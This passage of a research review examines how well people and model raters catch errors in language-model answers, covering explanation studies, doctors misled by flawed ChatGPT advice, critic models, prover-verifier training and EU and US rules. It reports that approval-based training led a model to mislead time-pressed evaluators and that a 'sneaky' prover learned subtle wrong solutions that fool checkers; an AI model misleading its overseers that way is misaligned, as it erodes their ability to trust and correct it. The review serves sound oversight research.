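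Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the gap is only about four judgements and could easily be due to chance. The students had passed an entry test that involved finding errors in worked solutions, so they were probably better at this than most people. Many of them could presumably solve the problems in their heads, so the working would add little. The two figures also combine right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from them whether the working made students accept more of the wrong ones.

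Three small language models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to give an immediate verdict, they were right 55.0% of the time if they saw only the answers and 84.8% of the time if they also saw the working. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when they supply something the reader lacks. That seems right, but the 55.0% was low partly because they chose the 40 answers so that about half of the immediate verdicts without the working would be wrong. When the models could reason before judging, they were right 85.0% of the time without the working, so reasoning for themselves helped them about as much as reading the explanation.

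### Do stronger models make errors easier to spot?

The models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students', so Zhu and colleagues used the three models as raters in larger tests. In one, they followed two small open models through four stages of training. One of these, Tulu 3.1 8B, improved its accuracy on school maths problems from 32.4% at the first stage to 88.2% at the last, but its balanced score rose only from 0.74 to 0.84.

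Zhu and colleagues conclude that training does not consistently make errors easier to spot. Their separate results for right and wrong answers support this better than the balanced score does. That score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 over training for both models on all four sets of questions, but nearly all of the increase came from raters getting better at confirming right answers. The change in their average success rate on wrong answers ranged from −9 to +3 percentage points.

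Preference training, in which a model learns to write the kind of answer that judges prefer, seems to have made some errors harder to catch. Before this training, when the raters saw Tulu's working on school maths problems, they caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had accepted without seeing it. After the training, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes cues that would otherwise make a reader suspicious.

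In an earlier experiment with people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) similarly found that training a model on human approval made people with limited time more likely to accept its wrong answers, but did not make the model better at the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models. The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. The last two columns show how often the raters rejected a wrong answer after reading the explanation.

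| Model | Accuracy | Rejected, if the rater had accepted the bare answer | Rejected, if the rater had rejected the bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok 4 | 71.6% | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% |

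The last column is more worrying because it shows how often an explanation turned a correct judgement into a mistaken one. After raters had correctly rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, reading the model's explanation led them to accept it nearly three-quarters of the time.

The raters could reason before judging an answer without an explanation but had to judge an explained answer immediately, so the lack of reasoning may have caused some of these reversals. A strong model's remaining errors also tend to be on harder questions, which small raters may lack the knowledge to judge. A doctor or lawyer might notice errors that these raters missed.

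The maths results are weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V3 got only about three of 200 competition problems wrong and Qwen3 about four, so their very low scores there mean little. Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% of those problems right and had the highest balanced score of the seven models (0.83), which doesn't fit the trend. The tests give reason to doubt that a more accurate model's remaining errors will be easier to see, but they don't establish that explanations get worse as models improve. Two ways of rewriting the explanations helped the raters.

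### Doctors who received wrong advice

Students with a few minutes for each maths problem are a poor guide to how professionals perform at work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

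The doctors could use their usual reference sources and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians scored the doctors' diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

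| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the cases in the second group had none. If the doctors in that group did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, and all six cases were equally hard, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. That would be almost 30 points below the other group's 90.5%.

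All of the doctors had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Good advice may have raised the first group's scores above what doctors achieve alone. All of the doctors had also received the training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not prevent the harm. The trial varied whether the advice was right, but not how ChatGPT justified it. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make them more cautious.

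### What explanations and sources do to judgement

The experiment by Kim and colleagues did vary the explanation. The figures given earlier covered only the wrong answers, on which explanations increased overreliance and sources reduced it. The right answers are needed to see whether either one helped people tell the difference:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average |
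|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Someone who accepted every answer would average 50%, so people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, and many participants probably found the wrong answers more plausible from the start. The low rejection rates therefore apply more to hard questions with tempting wrong answers than to ordinary use.

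Explanations raised the average by three points, but only because people accepted more of the right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a model is right 90% of the time, explanations with these effects would lead people to accept about ten more right answers and about 0.5 more wrong ones in every hundred answers. That would be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may often be the case in high-stakes decisions. A doctor who rejects a correct dose loses a few minutes looking it up, but a patient who gets the wrong dose could die.

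Explanations also made people less inclined to keep checking. When the answer was wrong and came without sources, adding an explanation raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

Sources helped partly because people read them. When the answer was wrong, people who opened at least one source rejected it 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to open sources, so those who did may already have been more careful. Those who opened a source still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

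People did much better in *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking study. They used the AI system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw an ordinary explanation used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts, and people who saw no explanation used 35.5%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only about 70 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

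The results may look so much better partly because the two documents behind each verdict were on the same page, one click away. People said they had based 67.8% of their decisions on the documents, more than on any other kind of information. People who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less. The task was also easier because anyone who doubted a verdict could choose to "do more research" without working out the right answer, whereas people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had to commit to an answer.

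People with nothing to consult can rate wrong answers as almost as accurate as right ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Each person saw one answer, either right or wrong, for at least 30 seconds. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63.

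A careful reader would have caught the wrong physics answer from its working, which multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing by it and so gave an acceleration of 8 instead of 2. Only someone who knew the drug could have noticed the error in the wrong drug answer, which gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Yet among people who saw a confidence cue, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly between topics.

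Some screenshots had source icons, and others stated how confident the chatbot was. The type of label made very little difference, but the level of stated confidence mattered slightly, with an average rating of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. Warren and colleagues had assigned these levels without regard to whether the answer was right, so an uninformative label influenced people about as much as the answer's correctness did. However, the study measured first impressions, and people had no decision to make and could not open the sources in a screenshot. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same researchers, only 39 said they never verify a chatbot's answers.

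### When explanations help

Explanations helped most clearly on the law school admission questions that Cohen and colleagues used. People who saw ChatGPT's written explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and replaced 47.5% of its wrong ones with the right answer. Both rates were the highest of any group in the experiment, so the explanations helped people correct wrong answers as well as accept right ones. A reader can check this kind of explanation against the question itself, whereas the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment consisted mostly of facts that a reader either knew or had to take on trust.

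Readers can also test an explanation that contains a contradiction, like the one about Brazil's population. But a contradiction helps only by accident, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in that experiment contained one.

Some experts seem to benefit too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

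Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those who worked without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find and correct a model's errors.

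The accuracy figures alone do not show that the reasoning helped doctors catch wrong answers, because accuracy would also rise if it persuaded them to accept more of the right diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave the short answer, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of GPT-4's and the radiologists' answers, the advantage over the short answer shrank to 2.5 points. A statement from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, says that short answers and bare lists can foster misplaced confidence. Any such harm did not show up in overall accuracy, since neither the radiologists given short answers nor those given lists did worse than radiologists without AI in the main comparison.

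In a chest imaging study, readers who saw better-quality reasons rejected fewer correct suggestions but accepted more incorrect ones, according to AuntMinnie's trade news report *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (August 2026). *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, summarises two earlier studies of doctors. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians agree more often with the suggested diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

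In the chest imaging study, readers with more expertise accepted fewer of the incorrect suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how much experience can help. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

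| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so nobody could have predicted from those cases which radiologists would resist a wrong one. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a real AI system, and the experiment did not test language-model explanations. Still, the results suggest that reviewers are most likely to accept a wrong answer when they ask about a subject they don't know well.

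## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

Experience protects some radiologists from wrong suggestions, but it takes years to gain, so researchers have looked for faster remedies. Some add information to the explanation, and others change what the reviewer sees or does first. A remedy can appear to work just by making reviewers suspicious of every answer, so we need to count both the wrong answers they catch and the right ones they reject.

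### Adding information to the explanation

Zhu and colleagues tested several ways to rewrite a model's explanation without changing its answer. In one method, a model compares the explanation with other answers to the same question and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the explanation so that likely errors are visible and doubtful steps sound tentative. If the explanation adds tax before a discount and the other answers add it afterwards, the new version would warn the reader about that step.

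Another method uses a fact-checker. A small model splits the explanation into separate claims, and a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether each is correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The small model then adds a visible note beside every claim not judged correct.

The remaining rewrites changed only the style. The table shows how much each method changed balanced verifiability, the score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Each range covers explanations from three small models.

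| Rewriting method | School maths | Competition maths | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Formal wording | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Shorter text | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
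| Comparison with other answers | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Notes from a fact-checker | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Comparison helped on every maths test, and the fact-checker's notes helped on every test of factual knowledge. Most of the gain came from raters catching more wrong answers. Of the wrong school maths answers from the model Tulu that raters had accepted without seeing its working, they caught 42.4% after reading the original explanation and 60.6% after reading the version rewritten by comparison. The fact-checker's notes raised the equivalent figure for Llama's MMLU answers from 29.3% to 50.9%. Raters mostly accepted right answers at least as often as before. The clearest exception was Llama's right answers to competition problems, which they accepted 2 to 5 percentage points less often after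 comparison.

Comparing answers made raters worse at catching errors in Tulu's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The share of these accepted errors that raters caught fell from 42.0% to 19.5%, probably because several of the answers repeated the same misconception, which made it look well founded.

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewording a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain. Rewording every answer or none usually worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence often did not reflect whether their answers were correct, so it was a poor guide to which ones needed a warning.

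All of these raters were language models, so the rewrites remain untested on professionals. The fact-checker was also far stronger than the models it checked. A hospital that already uses one of the best models can't check it with a much stronger one, though a drug database or an up-to-date guideline might serve the same purpose.

Presentation may matter more to people than to model raters. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people found 73.5% of errors in ordinary step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They found 80.6% in an interactive version of the same steps, 82.5% in one laid out like a computer program and 85.6% in one drawn as a graph. A diagram helps people keep track of which step depends on which. These rates don't show whether people also raised more false alarms.

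### Telling the reviewer where to look

The best evidence from professionals comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors trained in the use of AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberately inserted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation.

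According to the trial's registration, the rating was the average confidence of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A recommendation got a red light if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and an orange light if it was higher but below 100%. It got a green light only at 100%, and even then the standard safety warnings stayed on the screen.

Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of 44 doctors, errors in half the cases had lowered scores by 14.0 points, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the doctors did about 15 points better on those. But the score combines cases with good and bad advice, so we can't tell whether the ratings also led doctors to reject some correct recommendations.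 The doctors saw both cues together, so either one might account for the benefit.

The ratings may have looked more accurate than they would in ordinary use, because researchers inserted the errors and the rating models were not judging their own mistakes. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating advice from what appears to be the same model, and it might well approve its own mistakes. A green light on a wrong answer could then do more harm than showing no light.

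A larger study from Google DeepMind gives another reason for caution about ratings. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to use an AI fact-checker to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Showing them the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence led to overreliance. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. In this study, then, people shown the evidence did not catch errors by rejecting more right answers.

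The study also tested whether involving people improved accuracy. The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also giving them the evidence raised it to 91.3%. If the whole improvement came from those 280 sentences, people's accuracy on them rose to about 85%.

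As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them perform worse. A hospital that tests a tool on new users could therefore misjudge how well it performs a year later.

Sending people the doubtful cases also requires a model that is less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this approach with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions, from hard science to spotting deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even sending them exactly the right questions could not have raised accuracy by more than 8.9 points.

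On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. Seeing a second answer helped people accept correct suggestions more than it helped them reject wrong ones. These participants were also recruited online, and they did not do any of the tasks as part of their jobs.

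Software can also direct a reviewer's attention within a single explanation. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a display that marks suspect reasoning steps in red and draws arcs to the later steps they affect. But if the software marks the wrong step, the reviewer may spend less time on the one that contains the error.

### Training models to write for weaker readers

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that a weaker reader can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed one method, the prover-verifier game. It is based on a setup from the theory of computation in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier.

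Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to school maths problems with known answers:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are right.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do.
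3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, so it learns to recognise the latest tricks.
4. The prover trains against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

In the game, the verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1. The game is designed to achieve two properties, which real models only approximate. Completeness means that the helpful prover always answers correctly and the verifier always accepts its solutions with a score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution, including those from a prover trying to fool it.

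To see whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave paid contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover's solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the game, helpful solutions were as easy to judge as before training, and many more of them were right. The contractors' average accuracy combines right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether they rejected fewer right ones.

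The sneaky solutions also became harder for the contractors to spot, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method thus produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to train critics, and it could also supply errors to plant in tests of reviewers.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were hard for people to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. The method also needs problems with known answers, which is a serious obstacle for legal judgements or rare diseases.

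Making solutions checkable reduced accuracy, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of OpenAI's model at about 60% after training with a prover-verifier game, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. In high-stakes decisions, this loss isn't worth accepting unless reviewers catch most of the additional errors.

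Kim and Lee tried to avoid the cost by dividing the work, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model, the solver, trains only to get the answer right. Another, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form and has to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, so that the verifier still learns to resist them. On 1,024 school maths problems, the results were:

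| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on test problems, so it lost almost no accuracy. The ordinary game may look worse here than it should because its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. They used small, old models and did not test whether people could follow the translations.

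Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer. This is much weaker than faithfulness as defined earlier, because the translator's argument need not resemble how the solver found the answer.

Later work has found the same tension between correct and readable reasoning. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone lowered readability, as scored by a language model, by 2.1 points, while a method that trained the model with several other models as listeners kept the score high. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent at every step and still skip something that only a strong model could fill in. A doctor might find such an explanation easy to read but be unable to check it.

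### Asking another model to object

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer and describes them to the reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained critics to review computer code written by models. The critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks other than coding.

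Critic models reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject sound code. Contractors who worked with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. These contractors reviewed code for pay, so the result is closer to professional practice than most. It may not carry over to medicine or law, where nobody can run the answer to see if it fails.

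False alarms matter more when most answers are right. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 right ones. Only 8 of its 26 objections are correct. A reviewer who rejects every answer the critic objects to would catch 8 of the 10 errors but discard 18 right answers, so she has to check the objections too.

Mistakes that critics share with the answering model are harder to deal with. Suppose now that a critic misses a fifth of the 10 errors at random. Two errors get through, and a second, independent critic would reduce that to 0.4 on average. But if both critics share half of the answering model's mistakes, neither will object to those 5 errors. One critic then misses 6 errors (5 + 0.2 × 5), and two critics together still miss 5.2. Adding more critics of the same kind would make almost no difference.

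*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This is a problem for using critics to check the best models, where reviewers most need help.

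A critic model from another company seems worth using, but it is only a partial solution. *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses models to label data, got better results when a different model criticised the output than when a model criticised its own, perhaps because models tend to favour what they have written. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges of different kinds and from different companies still made many of the same errors. Using a company's more advanced model did not remove the overlap.

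Looking for contradictions misses errors that models share and repeat consistently, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). An objection from a critic model is therefore more useful than its approval. The reviewer can check the fault that an objection describes, but approval may mean only that the critic and the model it reviewed are wrong in the same way.

### Changing how reviewers work

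Reviewers can also change their own procedure, whatever model they use, for example by deciding before they see its advice. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced overreliance. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that such measures have not made people better at telling when to rely on a model. People who have already committed to an answer may keep it even when the model's answer is better.

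Doctors can make their own judgment before seeing a model's advice. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered questions about risk and treatment. They then saw advice from GPT-4 and could reconsider their answers. Because all of them answered before seeing the advice, the experiment can't show whether that order led to fewer errors than seeing the advice straight away.

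Reviewers can also save time by checking only the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false. Suppose the lender's model mentions the applicant's debt ratio, five years in the same job and a recent change of address. Only the ratio matters under the 40% rule, so the loan officer should check it against the payslip and skip the other two claims.

The evidence on what helps reviewers catch more errors is indirect. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts and answer each one, then asked people mainly about the parts where its answers were uncertain. Accuracy was 10 points higher than for people working without help on factual questions that required a search, 25 points higher on questions about long texts, and 18 points higher on very hard academic questions. Each gain was measured on at most about 30 questions. Accuracy did not improve on three tests of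 detecting deception, probably because the parts concerned the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. When the model lists the claims for people to check, it can leave out the most important one.

People check claims in different orders when they can choose their own. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 lay readers check statistical claims in an article against the underlying data. Some let the AI check first and then confirmed its verdict, some began with the data, and others did both side by side. They mostly checked the AI's conclusions by drawing charts. Their trust grew when several tools agreed, which is reasonable only if the tools don't share a mistake. The study was exploratory and too small to establish which order catches the most errors.

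A hospital or lender can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some among their ordinary cases. Researchers have tested professionals this way, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one such experiment with mammograms. The test has to include correct answers too, and somebody has to make sure no planted error reaches a real patient or applicant.

A test that plants errors for reviewers to find needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. Few reviewers will see 100 planted errors, so the results are more useful for comparing departments or procedures than for grading individuals. The rate also applies only to errors like the planted ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

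### Reviewing one recommendation

Suppose a guideline halves the dose of a drug when a patient's kidney function falls below 30, and a model recommends half the usual dose because the patient's result is 28. The steps below come from separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence. Following them for every prescription would take too long, so a hospital might keep them for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

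1. The doctor reads the record and writes down the dose she would give before she opens the recommendation. She writes "full dose". This should make her less likely to accept a wrong answer, but she has to be willing to change her mind.
2. She looks at the kidney results and the guideline before she reads the model's argument. In the Google DeepMind study, evidence without a verdict helped people and did not mislead them when the AI was wrong.
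3. She picks out the claims that would change the dose if they were false, which are the result of 28 and the threshold of 30, and opens the source for each. The threshold is right. The 28 is real too, but it dates from March, and a newer result is 34. Opening sources went with catching more wrong answers in the experiment with 308 people described earlier.
4. She searches for anything the explanation leaves out, such as an allergy, another drug that affects the kidneys or a newer guideline. Clinicians in one study described earlier missed about half of the omissions, so she works from a fixed list.
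5. She asks a model from another company for the strongest objection to the full dose. It replies that the newer result may be unreliable because the patient had just received fluids. She looks this up before acting on it, since critics invent faults, and finds no record of any fluids. If the critic had raised no objection, she would have had little reason to feel safer, because it might share the first model's mistake.
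6. She prescribes the full dose and records her first decision, the model's advice and her final decision. Once the hospital has enough of these records from cases with known answers, including seeded errors, it can work out how often the advice corrected a doctor and how often it led one astray.

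## What do laws and professional rules require reviewers to be able to check?

Existing rules are much less specific than those six steps. Some concern what professionals must be able to review before acting on a model's advice. Others give rights to the person affected, such as a refused borrower, who usually sees much less than the reviewer does.

### The basis for medical advice

Decision-support software must meet four conditions to qualify for the US exemption from device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as test results and guidelines. It must support the professional's judgement rather than replace it, and its purpose must include letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

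This last condition applies to the developer. It doesn't oblige a doctor to review anything, and it depends on what the software is for, not on what doctors do with it. In guidance dated 29 January 2026, which is not legally binding, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, and how good that information has to be
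- a plain-language account of its method, the data behind it and the studies that tested it
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any inputs that are missing or look wrong.

In one of the FDA's examples, which is close to the dosing case, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it applies and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. It also reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. The doctor can therefore check the answer against its sources. A derivation with a citation for each step would best support this check. A counterfactual alone would not be enough, because it cites no evidence.

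The condition is harder to apply to language models. The "basis" for a recommendation could mean the reasons that support it or how the software reached it. In a program that applies fixed rules these are the same, but in a language model they may differ. The FDA wants doctors to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient", which suggests it means how the software reached the recommendation, although its stated aim, that doctors should rely on their own judgement, requires only the supporting reasons. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a version of the guidance issued earlier the same month, lists AI among the subjects the FDA did not address.

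The FDA applies its device rules to software for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output. It does not plan to enforce those rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from ordinary records, but it would if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington notes that the FDA did not define "time critical", so developers have to infer what counts from such examples.

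### A refused phone contract

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, interprets this right. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

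An expert appointed by the Vienna court hearing the case thought CK should get the formula and her value for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could test the explanation.

The Court of Justice held instead that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in a way that lets CK understand which of her data the firm had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. But the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

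The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. CK can also check that the firm's data about her are correct. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to confirm that the decision was really based on the information she received, but the ruling gives her no way to do this. If the firm claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see. A regulator or court is therefore better able than CK to find out whether the explanation is true.

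The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant whose refusal a loan officer has properly reviewed.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with AI. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to interpret a system's output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. They therefore need to judge the output, but the article does not require a particular kind of explanation.

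Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

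Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people demand an explanation when a decision that relies on the output of a listed high-risk system seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". For the loan applicant, this might be a short statement that the model recommended refusal, that an officer reviewed the recommendation, and that the decision depended on her debts. Unlike the GDPR right, this right applies even when a person made the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for companies that use AI.

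It is unclear whether anyone can use this right before December 2027. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the Act's timetable, the general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the chapter containing Article 86 is not among the postponed parts. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

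### Reasons for refusing credit

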